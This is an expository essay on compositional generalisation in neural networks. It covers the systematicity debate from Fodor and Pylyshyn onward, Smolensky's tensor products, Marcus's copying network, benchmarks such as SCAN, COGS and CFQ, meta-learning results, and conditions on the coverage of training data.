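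Behaviour can still be evidence of how a system works internally. The philosopher Gareth Evans considered a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. He suggested teaching a speaker a sentence with a new name, Fz, and then checking whether the speaker also understands Gz and Hz. A speaker who knew the rule for combining names and predicates would understand them at once, but one who had memorised the 100 sentences separately would have no basis for understanding them. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) connects Evans's proposal to current tests of neural networks.

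Anyone who wants to use a network on new cases ultimately cares about its behaviour. But no test covers every combination, and an explanation of why a network succeeds on the tested combinations is a reason to expect it to succeed on the others.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there were no serious proposals for building constituent structure into networks. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a general method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). A network has to represent "John loves Mary" as a vector, or list of numbers. Adding up one vector for each word would give "Mary loves John" the same representation, because it has the same words. Smolensky's method binds each word, called a filler, to its role in the sentence before adding the vectors.

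In a small example, let the fillers be John = (3, 0), Mary = (0, 3) and loves = (3, −3). The roles are

agent = (1, 2, 2)/3, verb = (2, 1, −2)/3, patient = (2, −2, 1)/3.

The three role vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. This operation is the tensor product, and here it needs 2 × 3 = 6 units.

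| Binding | Units for the filler's first entry | Units for the filler's second entry |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| loves as verb | 2, 1, −2 | −2, −1, 2 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 3, 3, 0 | 0, −3, 3 |

To find who does the loving, the network multiplies each half of the sum by the agent role, entry by entry, and adds the products. The first half gives (3×1 + 3×2 + 0×2)/3 = 3 and the second gives (0×1 − 3×2 + 3×2)/3 = 0, so the result is (3, 0), which is John. Unbinding with the patient role gives (0, 3), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" is encoded as (4, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 4), and unbinding with the agent role then gives Mary.

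So a vector spread over many units can have recoverable parts, and whatever lets this network represent one of the two sentences also lets it represent the other. In this respect the proposal answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. Chater and Oaksford (1990) made a similar point in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*. They wrote that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations, so the main disagreement could not be about whether representations have structure.

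It is less clear that tensor products explain systematicity. The example works because its designer chose to use the same vector for John as agent and as patient. A network could instead use two unrelated vectors, and then learning about John in one role would not help with the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Smolensky himself accepted that systematicity comes almost automatically in a symbolic system but takes considerable ingenuity in a connectionist one.

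A second difficulty is whether the parts cause the system's behaviour, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of the physical counterparts of the symbols. In the sum above, no unit represents John alone. The 3 in the first unit is the sum of 1 from John and 2 from "loves". One could say that John's representation is present because an operation can recover it, or that it is absent until the operation does so.

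The method also needs more units for each level of nesting. If the sentence is itself a filler in a longer one, such as "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", each of its six numbers has to be multiplied by a three-entry role, which takes 18 units, and another level takes 54. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave this need for a larger network as one of their reasons for thinking that networks couldn't be productive.

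### Marcus and the last digit

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (1998) turned the argument into a claim about learning. He gave a network with 10 input, 10 hidden and 10 output units the task of copying ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, it learned the task easily. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. Given 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

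The reason lies in how training changes the weights. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit, the change after each example is

Δw = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · h.

Here η is the learning rate, t the right output, o the network's actual output (between 0 and 1) and h the activity of the hidden unit. For the last digit t is always 0, so the formula becomes −η · o²(1 − o) · h, which is never positive. With η = 0.1, o = 0.5 and h = 0.8, the weight drops by 0.01. Each training example pushes the last output towards 0, whatever the input. The other nine outputs do not appear in the formula, so these weights are not affected by those outputs having learned to copy.

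The input weights have a similar problem. Training changes each weight from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input is always 0 during training, so its weights keep their random starting values. When that input is 1 at test, its signal passes through these random weights, and the network has not learned to turn on the last output in response.

Marcus used the term "training space" for the set of inputs whose feature values all appeared in training. This is much the same as the compositional support described earlier. An odd number lies outside the training space because no training example had a 1 in the last place.

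The data don't determine the right answer here, as with the learner in the first section that received only even numbers. Marcus agreed that it was perfectly reasonable to infer that the last digit is always 0, but he objected that people infer something else. He reports that the adults he asked consistently expected the last digit to be copied too, although he tested them informally and gives no figures. A similar case is easier to check. Told that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H, almost anyone will turn S O C into C O S, though none of those three letters appears in the examples.

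His explanation was that people have operations over variables. A variable is a placeholder such as x, and an operation such as "copy x" works the same way whatever x holds. A computer's copy instruction will handle a 1 in the last place even if no earlier input had one there. The network instead learned ten separate tasks, one for each output.

People have done a lot of copying before they meet such a puzzle, so Marcus also gave his network some experience. He first trained it to copy all the numbers, both even and odd, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It did not extend the reversal to odd numbers. One earlier task is far less experience than a person has, but Marcus argued that the amount made no difference as long as the digit was new to the function being learned.

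Other designs do solve the problem. A network with a single input and a single output, joined by a weight of 1, could move along the number and copy one digit at a time. Marcus accepted that this would work but regarded the network as a symbolic copying program built out of units, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma still applied. Like this design, transformers use the same weights at every position, so Marcus's result on the last digit doesn't carry over to them directly.

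The equations also describe only how weights change during training, so they do not show that a language model will fail on S O C when the examples are in its prompt (in-context learning).

### Are minds that systematic, and do symbols guarantee it?

Human systematicity has gaps. Someone can know every word in "the man kicked the bucket" and not know that it means he died. Smolensky went further and suggested that a network's representation of "coffee" would differ depending on whether it came from "can with coffee" or "man with coffee". If meanings shift this much with context, knowing the words in a new phrase does not guarantee understanding it.

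Fodor and Pylyshyn treated idioms as exceptions, and admitted that nobody knew exactly how compositional natural languages are. But they had a good reply to the idea that all word meanings shift with context. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Saying that the meanings are similar does not help without an account of which kind of similarity keeps the inference valid.

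People are largely systematic, which both sides could accept. A Classical theory predicts complete systematicity and has to explain the gaps, for example through limits of memory, while a connectionist theory has to explain why there are so few gaps. Defenders of networks can also appeal to memory limits. If a person who works out a sentence with pencil and paper understood the grammar all along, a language model that solves a problem only when it can write out the steps might deserve the same credit.

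Another objection is that symbolic systems are systematic only because their designers make them so. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a grammar that puts Ann in one class of names and Bill and Claire in another, and allows only the first class to be the subject of "introduced". Its symbols would have meaningful parts, yet it could express "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". They reply that such a grammar is strictly more complex than the ordinary one and needs a special justification, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. Not everyone was satisfied with this. In 2014, Phillips and Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them, to identify which symbolic theories must be systematic.

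The reply from simplicity is incomplete. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists what in nature enforces systematicity, and one can equally ask why the simpler grammar should occur in nature. Perhaps brains favour compact solutions. With ten names and ten relations, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sentences of the form aRb, but a grammar needs only 20 words and a rule to generate them. If a preference for compactness explains systematicity in brains, a similar preference in the training of neural networks could give connectionists the mechanism they lacked. Experiments are needed to show whether training has such a preference.

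### Restatements since 2024

Large language models write grammatical sentences and computer programs, which many people had thought impossible without compositional processing. Russin and colleagues argue that this reopens the question. They describe two ways to get networks to generalise compositionally. One is to build a preference for such solutions into the architecture. The other is metalearning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and so learns how to learn a new one. They suggest that the ordinary training of language models is partly metalearning. Metalearning is a more promising answer to Marcus than training on one earlier task, because the network could learn the general procedure itself from the many tasks.

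In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with metalearning. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues dispute this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). In their view, a training method that reliably produces systematic networks from random starting points would meet the challenge, because it would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. A single systematic network would not be enough, since Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that one could exist.

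Goodale and Mascarenhas set a stricter standard. They object that Lake and Baroni neither show how their training guarantees systematic behaviour nor explain that behaviour when it appears. Woydt and colleagues' standard seems closer to the 1988 demand for a mechanism that enforces systematicity, because a training method that worked every time would be such a mechanism even if nobody yet understood it. If the networks it produced turned out to contain a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn would call them implementations of the Classical theory, but the networks would handle new combinations just as well.

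## Can networks learn to combine known parts in new ways?

By 2018 neural networks could translate well between human languages, which is hard to do without handling new combinations of familiar words. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) built SCAN, a small artificial language, to find out how far this ability goes. SCAN became one of the most widely used tests of compositional generalisation.

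### The SCAN commands

The task in SCAN is to turn a written command into a list of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP (turn left, then jump), and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. "Opposite" means turning right round before acting, and "around" means making four quarter turns and acting after each one. In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the walking comes first:

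LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK

"Jump opposite left" then adds LTURN LTURN JUMP, for a total of 11 actions. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands. Each command has exactly one correct action sequence, which anyone who knows what every word does can work out.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it as a vector. One network read the command and another wrote the actions. The researchers tried 180 designs, with five training runs each, and held back different commands for each test. The table gives the average score of the best design.

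| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Those that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks needed few examples to do well on random commands. One design got about 93% right after training on 4% of the commands (roughly 840), and 54% right after training on 2%. Lake and Baroni stressed that this was an important positive result. But even at 2%, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training data, either alone or as half of a longer command, so the networks mostly had to join two familiar halves.

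The test with longer outputs mixes two difficulties. The training set has no outputs longer than 22 actions, and it also has no phrases such as "walk around left thrice". "Walk around left" takes 8 actions, so doing it three times takes 24, which is over the limit. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form. The training data do include "around" and "thrice" in other combinations, so a person could probably work out what the phrase means. Part of the trouble was when the networks stopped writing. When Lake and Baroni made the best network continue until it had written the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

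### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" did not

In the "turn left" and "jump" tests, the training data contained the tested command only by itself, along with every combination of the other commands. For example, a network might learn "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", and then have to carry out "jump twice". On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, this should be easy for any mind that understands the training commands.

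"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK). The networks were therefore trained many times to output LTURN in different places, though the words "turn left" never appeared in a longer training command. JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". In all the other training examples JUMP was wrong at every position, so training made it less probable there, much as training pushed the last digit towards 0 in Marcus's copying network.

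The vectors inside the network show the same difference. Lake and Baroni compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so learning "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

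Lake and Baroni accepted that the test might be unfair, since a network with a single example of "jump" could lack evidence that it is the same kind of word as "walk", so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, rising to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a general rule for "twice" and "around" should get nearly everything right once it has enough examples to see that "jump" behaves like "walk". The gradual rise looks more like a network learning "jump" one group of commands at a time.

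Even with "turn left", where the network mostly succeeded, its errors followed an odd pattern. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Random errors would have been spread more evenly and would probably have been more common in the longer command.

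Lake and Baroni also tried a small translation task to see whether the problem went beyond SCAN. They trained a network on 10,000 short English sentences with French translations, and added "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"), which contains a made-up word, 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight variations correctly for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

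### How often ordinary training finds a compositional solution

Perhaps chance determines whether a network learns to combine parts. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, tested this with 50,000 recurrent networks and a simple task. A lookup table turns each string of three binary digits into another, with no pattern. If table g turns 000 into 010, and table c turns 010 into 101, then g followed by c turns 000 into 101. A network has to memorise each table, but it can then work out any combination of them.

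Liška and colleagues used 8 tables, which gave 64 ordered pairs, and held back two of the eight possible inputs for each pair. The networks got 19.6% of these cases right on average. About 2% of the networks scored over 80%, and 0.75% scored over 90%. To test whether random starting weights explained these few successes, they retrained 1,000 times from one of the best sets of starting weights and 1,000 times from one of the worst. They found no effect on the chance of success, and concluded that the random order of the training examples made the difference.

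Even the successful networks generalised only to new inputs for pairs of tables they had seen in training, and not well to new pairs. Liška and colleagues think the networks treated the name of each pair as a single label rather than as two table names. In a separate experiment, they trained a network's internal state directly to keep track of which table to apply next. That network got 96% of cases right across all the tables and pairs, although it had never trained on a pair. So this type of network can represent a compositional solution, but ordinary training rarely finds one.

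### COGS and CFQ

Two later tests use sentences closer to ordinary English. In COGS, a network translates a sentence into a logical formula. For example, "The puppy slept" becomes a formula meaning that there is a puppy, x₁, and that x₁ is the one who sleeps. The test covers 21 kinds of new combination, most of them with nouns or verbs that appeared in only one kind of context during training. The transformer published with the test scored 35%.

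In CFQ, a network turns questions about subjects such as films into database queries. CFQ introduced a new way of dividing the questions between training and test. The questions are generated from a set of rules, with a record of which rules, and which combinations of rules, went into each one. The training and test sets are then chosen so that the individual rules are about equally common in both but the combinations differ as much as possible. In a toy version, training might contain "Did Ann direct the film?" and "Who produced the film?", while the test contains "Did Ann produce the film?" and "Who directed the film?". Every part occurs equally often in both sets, but all the pairings in the test set are new.

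Compound divergence measures how much the combinations differ between the training and test questions, and is about 0 when the questions are divided at random. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) report that a transformer trained on about 100,000 questions was right over 98% of the time at a divergence of 0, but less than 20% at 0.7. This measure is useful because it shows how accuracy falls gradually as the combinations become less familiar, whereas SCAN's tests give only a few separate scores.

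Tsarkov and colleagues then tested whether more data would close the gap, using up to nearly 900,000 questions. Even at that size, a divergence of only 0.2 gave an error rate about ten times higher than a random division. But at high divergence the error rate was still falling at the largest size, whereas with a random division it had levelled off. They kept the size of the network and the length of training fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how a larger network would have performed with the same data.

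### Better settings for the same networks

Some of the low scores came from poor choices in training and design. The COGS transformer, for example, was trained with early stopping, a standard practice in which training ends once the network stops improving on held-out data from the training distribution. A transformer soon gets nearly 100% of that data right, so training ended early. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that accuracy on the new combinations keeps rising long after that. Turning off early stopping alone raised the score from 35% to 65%, and further changes raised it to 81%. All of their versions scored 100% on ordinary held-out data, so that test could not have shown which was best.

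Csordás and colleagues also changed how the transformer represents word order. The original design marks where each token is by adding a vector specific to its position. A network trained on outputs of up to 22 actions has not learned how to use the vector for position 30. Relative position encodings instead represent the distance between two tokens, so the network treats tokens three places apart the same way wherever they occur.

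On SCAN's test with longer outputs, relative encodings raised accuracy from 0% to 20%. The "around left thrice" phrases missing from training make up 80% of that test, so a network that solved everything else would score about 20%. When Csordás and colleagues raised the cutoff so that training included outputs of up to 26 actions, and thus some of these phrases, accuracy reached 61%. It reached 100% in a version that also used the same weights in every layer, which lets the network reuse an operation at any step. Relative encodings therefore solved most of the difficulty with length, but they did not teach the network to combine "around" and "thrice" without examples.

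Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, trained many variants of small transformers from scratch and evaluated them on twelve tests. In one, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 8 digits and then had to add numbers of 9 or 10 digits. Accuracy was 0.5% with the original position encoding and 98.8% with one of the relative encodings. Adding a component that can copy symbols straight from the input to the output raised accuracy on COGS from 17.7% to 52.0%. Changing how the network writes its answers, together with other improvements, raised it to 78.4%.

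Each of these changes helped on several tests. Csordás and colleagues, for example, also raised accuracy on PCFG, a test that uses operations on lists, from 50% to 85% for longer sequences and from 72% to 96% for new combinations. They contrast this with earlier methods that reached 100% on SCAN by adding symbolic components but gained little on other tests.

However, no single setting was best on every task. The encoding that did so well on addition scored 1.0% on writing a sequence twice, while a slightly different relative encoding scored 48.6%. In Ontañón and colleagues' comparisons of position encodings, copying components and network sizes, accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test never rose above about 1%. Better position encodings don't link "jump" to the other verbs. Some settings also seem to work because they match the structure of the task. For example, Marcus said that people have a copying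 operation that ordinary networks lack, and here the designers built it in.

### Prompting a large language model

Another approach changes the input and leaves the network as it is. In least-to-most prompting, a large language model breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, with the earlier answers available for the later ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example from SCAN, in which the command "look around right thrice and walk twice" breaks down into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".

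*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model got 99.7% of SCAN right when its prompts contained 8 examples of how to break up a command and 14 examples of how to translate a short one. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it got 16%. SCAN's commands had been public for years, so the model might have seen them in training. But if it had memorised the answers, it should have done much better than 16% with chain-of-thought prompting.

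The result is impressive, since recurrent networks had needed hundreds of examples or more, but it is partly due to the prompt. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, so a person who knows the grammar can cover it with a few well-chosen examples. Most of the task is breaking up the command correctly, and the examples show how to do that. CFQ's grammar has 211 rules, so the same approach would need a much longer prompt or different examples for each question.

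The method also avoids most of the difficulty of writing long outputs. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the model writes its answers as short Python expressions, which a script expands into the full list of actions. For "jump thrice", the model only has to write that JUMP occurs three times. Another task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, was done without this help. On that task, the accuracy reported in the survey falls from 94.0% for lists of 4 words to 74.0% for lists of 12.

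### Meta-learning for compositionality

Prompting gives a model the right procedure at inference time. In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried to make a network learn such a procedure during training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on a long series of small artificial languages. They published it in *Nature* and claimed that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

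Each training episode uses its own language, with a randomly generated grammar in which four words stand for coloured circles and three act as functions on them. The network receives 14 study examples and a new instruction, called the query, and must produce the right circles. It trains on 100,000 episodes. Because the meanings of the words change between episodes, memorising what "dax" means doesn't help, and the network has to work it out from the study examples. At test, any learning about a new language happens in context.

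The supplement to the paper prints a full sample task, which includes these study examples:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |

"Wif" repeats a colour three times, "zup" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it. "Gazzer" occurs only by itself in the study examples, like "jump" in SCAN. One query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives green red green, and the part after it gives yellow yellow yellow. Swapping them gives yellow yellow yellow green red green, which is longer than any answer in the study examples.

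Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave this task to people as well as to the network. They recruited 30 people online and excluded five who missed attention checks. The other 25 could see the study examples throughout. They gave exactly the right answer to 80.7% of the queries, and to 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that people generalise systematically, though they make some errors, and it replaces the 2018 paper's guesses about human performance with a measurement.

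The best of ten training runs produced a network that answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. The average run scored 92.9%. An identical transformer trained only on the 14 study examples, in the ordinary way, answered none of the queries correctly in any of ten runs.

When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers in proportion to the network's probabilities, the network was right 82.4% of the time, very close to the human figure. It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes people did, such as giving one circle for each word. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had replaced the correct answers with typical human mistakes in 20% of the training cases. A symbolic model that knew the grammar and made the same types of mistakes predicted people's answers about equally well. But the network had a clear advantage in another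 experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of made-up instructions without any examples.

Lake and Baroni also tried MLC on SCAN and COGS. They made new episodes by shuffling word meanings, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another. The table compares the results with those of the same transformer after ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
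| SCAN, "jump" in new combinations | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, 18 kinds of new word use | 93.92% | 99.13% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | not reported | 0% |
| COGS, 3 kinds of new sentence structure | not reported | 0% |

The gain on "jump" is very large, and it fits the explanation that earlier networks failed because they had no evidence that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". Shuffling the meanings supplies this evidence, because over many episodes every verb takes on every other verb's role. But Lake and Baroni chose which words to shuffle, which in effect told the network which words belong together. They call this a minimal use of structural knowledge and suggest that a learner could pick up such groups from how words are distributed. Shuffling words gives no relevant practice for longer outputs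 or new sentence structures, and the network got nothing right on those tests.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after meta-learning, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### The 2026 critique

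Lake and Baroni tested people and networks on ten queries from one grammar. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who object that MLC does not explain systematicity, also tested how systematically the network behaves, using 100 new random queries with the same grammar and study examples. They used the version that generalised best, which Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. For each query, they tried every way of assigning the words to the colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 queries, under some for 24 and under none for 25.

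In the vocabulary of the table above, the network could answer "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" but often failed on "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs in one word. It gave the correct answer to the second, green green green red green red, in only 46% of cases. This rose to 64% when Goodale and Mascarenhas, at Lake's suggestion, also shuffled the order of the study examples. If an answer based on a different grouping of the words is also accepted, the two figures become 70% and 86%.

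The network's accuracy also depended on the colour. It answered this query correctly 62% of the time when the word that appeared only by itself stood for green, but only 16% of the time when it stood for yellow. If the network had learned a general rule and occasionally slipped in applying it, the colour would not have affected accuracy so much.

Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed the meaning of the word for "three times" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. All the functions in Lake and Baroni's training episodes had produced between 2 and 8 circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour between 2 and 8 times, though less accurately towards the upper end, where training examples were rarer. It could not learn to repeat a colour 9 times, or even once. In those two cases, it could not even copy an answer given in its study examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained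 a new network without any functions of length 4, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour 4 times, although it had trained on both shorter and longer functions.

Lake and Baroni report a more successful test in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, where the network correctly applied 26 functions that had not occurred in training over 99% of the time. But all of those functions had length 8 and came from the same generator as the training functions, so they were new functions of a familiar kind, whereas repeating something 9 times could not occur in a training episode. Lake and Baroni had stated this limit themselves, writing that meta-learning works when a new episode falls within the distribution of the training episodes, even if the query is unlike the study examples, but will not by itself extend to new kinds of episode. The failures on the 100 queries are harder to explain this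 way, because the grammar in that experiment had not changed.

How much the failures matter also depends on how people would do on the same queries, which Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test. People made mistakes on about a fifth of the original queries, so they would probably make some on the new ones. But it is hard to imagine someone who can learn a word for "three times" or "five times" but not "four times", and Goodale and Mascarenhas are right that anyone who claims human-like generalisation should check this.

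Much broader practice is a possible remedy. If the ordinary training of language models is partly metalearning, as Russin and colleagues suggest, a large language model should do fairly well on the same task. When Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on their task in 2023, it got at most 58% of the queries right, and 14% when the examples were in random order instead of sorted from short to long. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58% as evidence that broad training is not enough, but this evidence is now weak because GPT-4 is several generations old and was not a reasoning model.

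## What must the training data contain for new combinations to work?

Lake and Baroni's 2018 networks carried out nearly all randomly chosen SCAN commands but almost no new commands with "jump", a word that occurred only by itself in the training data. Lake and Baroni tried the same designs in both tests, so the difference came from the data. Later researchers have tried to work out what training data must contain before anyone can expect a network to handle new combinations. The main idea is coverage, meaning that every part must occur in training in enough positions and alongside enough other parts.

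### Covering the grid

Suppose a shop sells badges in four colours and four shapes, and each badge's price is an amount for its colour plus an amount for its shape. A customer knows the prices of eight of the 16 badges and wants to work out the other eight. The table shows two possible sets of eight known prices, a linked set and a blocked set.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
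| Red | both sets | both sets | – | – |
| Blue | blocked | both sets | linked | – |
| Green | – | – | both sets | both sets |
| Yellow | linked | – | blocked | both sets |

Both sets have compositional support, because each includes every colour and every shape. In the notation of *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, the condition is

supp P(zₖ) = supp Q(zₖ) for every slot k.

P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, zₖ is the part in slot k (here a colour or a shape), and supp is the set of parts with non-zero probability.

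A customer who knows the blocked set can't work out the price of a red star. If the amounts for red and blue go up by 5 and those for circle and square go down by 5, all eight known prices stay the same, but a red star costs 5 more. In the linked set, if red goes up by 5, square must go down by 5 to keep the price of a red square the same. Blue must then go up by 5, triangle down by 5, and so on through the whole table. Every colour goes up by 5 and every shape goes down by 5, so all 16 prices stay the same and the customer can work out the missing ones.

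A training set has connected support if, for every way of dividing the parts into two non-empty groups, some training example contains a part from each group. The blocked set lacks connected support because red, blue, circle and square never occur with any of the other parts.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) extended this point to a much broader class of tasks. Each task combines up to K of M modules. A module is a table of weights, and adding the chosen tables together gives the weights of a small network. The model under test receives an input and a description of the chosen modules, and must produce the small network's output. If the training tasks are not connected, different sets of modules can produce the same training data, so no learner can tell them apart. With 16 modules and up to 3 per task, networks did worse on new combinations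 when the training data lacked either compositional or connected support. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones noticeably reduced performance.

Coverage of this kind is not enough by itself. The earlier example of pictures with two sprites has both kinds of support, but the network that failed on it had an R² of −0.50 on the full set of pairs. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and always guessing the average scores 0. A second network had the right structure built in, with separate parts that drew each sprite and a known rule for laying one over the other, and it scored 0.95 on the same pairs.

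The paper proves that a network with such a structure will generalise if it fits the training data, under some further conditions. One is that the training pictures show enough of each part. If two sprites always overlap, for example, some of the sprite behind never appears. The proof also makes the strong assumption that the network already has the right rule for combining the parts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that does not need this assumption.

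### What a model that adds can and cannot extend

Whether coverage is enough therefore depends on how a model extends what it has learned. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked this out for kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of features, and training changes only the weights that add those features up. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. The model's output for an input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs:

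f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between x and training input xᵢ, and aᵢ is a weight learned in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle.

Let the similarity be k₀ for two inputs with no part in common and k₁ for two with one part in common. If training did not include a red star, every training input shares at most one part with it. The output is then

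f(red star) = k₀·a(all) + (k₁ − k₀)·(a(red) + a(star)),

where a(all) is the sum of all the weights, a(red) the sum for red training inputs and a(star) the sum for stars. So the output for a new pair is always a constant plus an amount for the colour and an amount for the shape. For a training pair, the model can also add an amount for that exact pair, which lets it fit any training data. When inputs have three or more parts, it can also use amounts for any smaller combinations that occurred in training.

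A model like this can in principle extend the badge prices, or any task in which the answer is a sum. In one example, Lippl and Stachenfeld had it add two numbers between −4 and 4, after training on every pair that contained a 0. Its answers for new pairs were in proportion to the right ones but too small. For a training set built from p rows and the matching p columns of the grid, with the numbers balanced around zero, they proved that the model gives m times the right answer, where

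m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S is the share of the features' strength that represents each single number, and the remaining 1 − 2S represents the exact pair. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the model answers 4 for 2 + 4 instead of 6. The answer is too small because training distributes each answer over all the available features. Part of the 4 in 0 + 4 is assigned to the pair (0, 4), which does not help with 2 + 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. With three rows and columns, m rises to 0.86.

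Other tasks are impossible for such a model. Suppose that items A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to give a positive number for two items from the same group and a negative number otherwise. Training includes all 36 ordered pairs except (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C). A person could easily work these four out, since A goes with B and B goes with C. For the model, let u be the amount for an item in first place (with the constant included) and v the amount for an item in second place. It needs

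u(A) + v(C) > 0 and u(D) + v(F) > 0,

u(A) + v(F) < 0 and u(D) + v(C) < 0.

The first line implies that u(A) + u(D) + v(C) + v(F) is positive, and the second implies that it is negative. So the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, even though it has trained on the other 32. Ordering doesn't create this contradiction, because the model can give each item a size. If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, the model can compare A with C by subtracting one size from the other.

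Even when a model could solve a task by adding up values for parts of the input, it may learn a shortcut instead. In one example, objects come in six colours, three warm and three cool, and six shapes, three round and three angular. When the instruction is "colour", warm objects go left and cool ones go right. When it is "shape", round objects go left and angular ones go right. The training data include no objects that are both cool and round. Of the remaining 27 objects, 18 go left under "colour" and 18 go right under "shape". A model that ignores the objects and always answers "left" for "colour" and "right" for "shape" is therefore right on two thirds of the training cases and wrong on every held-out case. Depending on their features, the kernel models got either all of the held-out cases right or none.

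Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour in ordinary deep networks trained on pictures of digits and everyday objects. The networks' sums for new combinations were too small, but became more accurate as the training set covered more of the grid. On the pictorial version of the instruction task, networks did worse than chance when training left out the whole group, but better than chance when it left out a smaller part, which makes the shortcut less accurate on the training data. The theory's strict limits hold only for models with fixed features, so a network that changes its features during training might solve the grouping task. Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test large language models.

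### More data or more variety?

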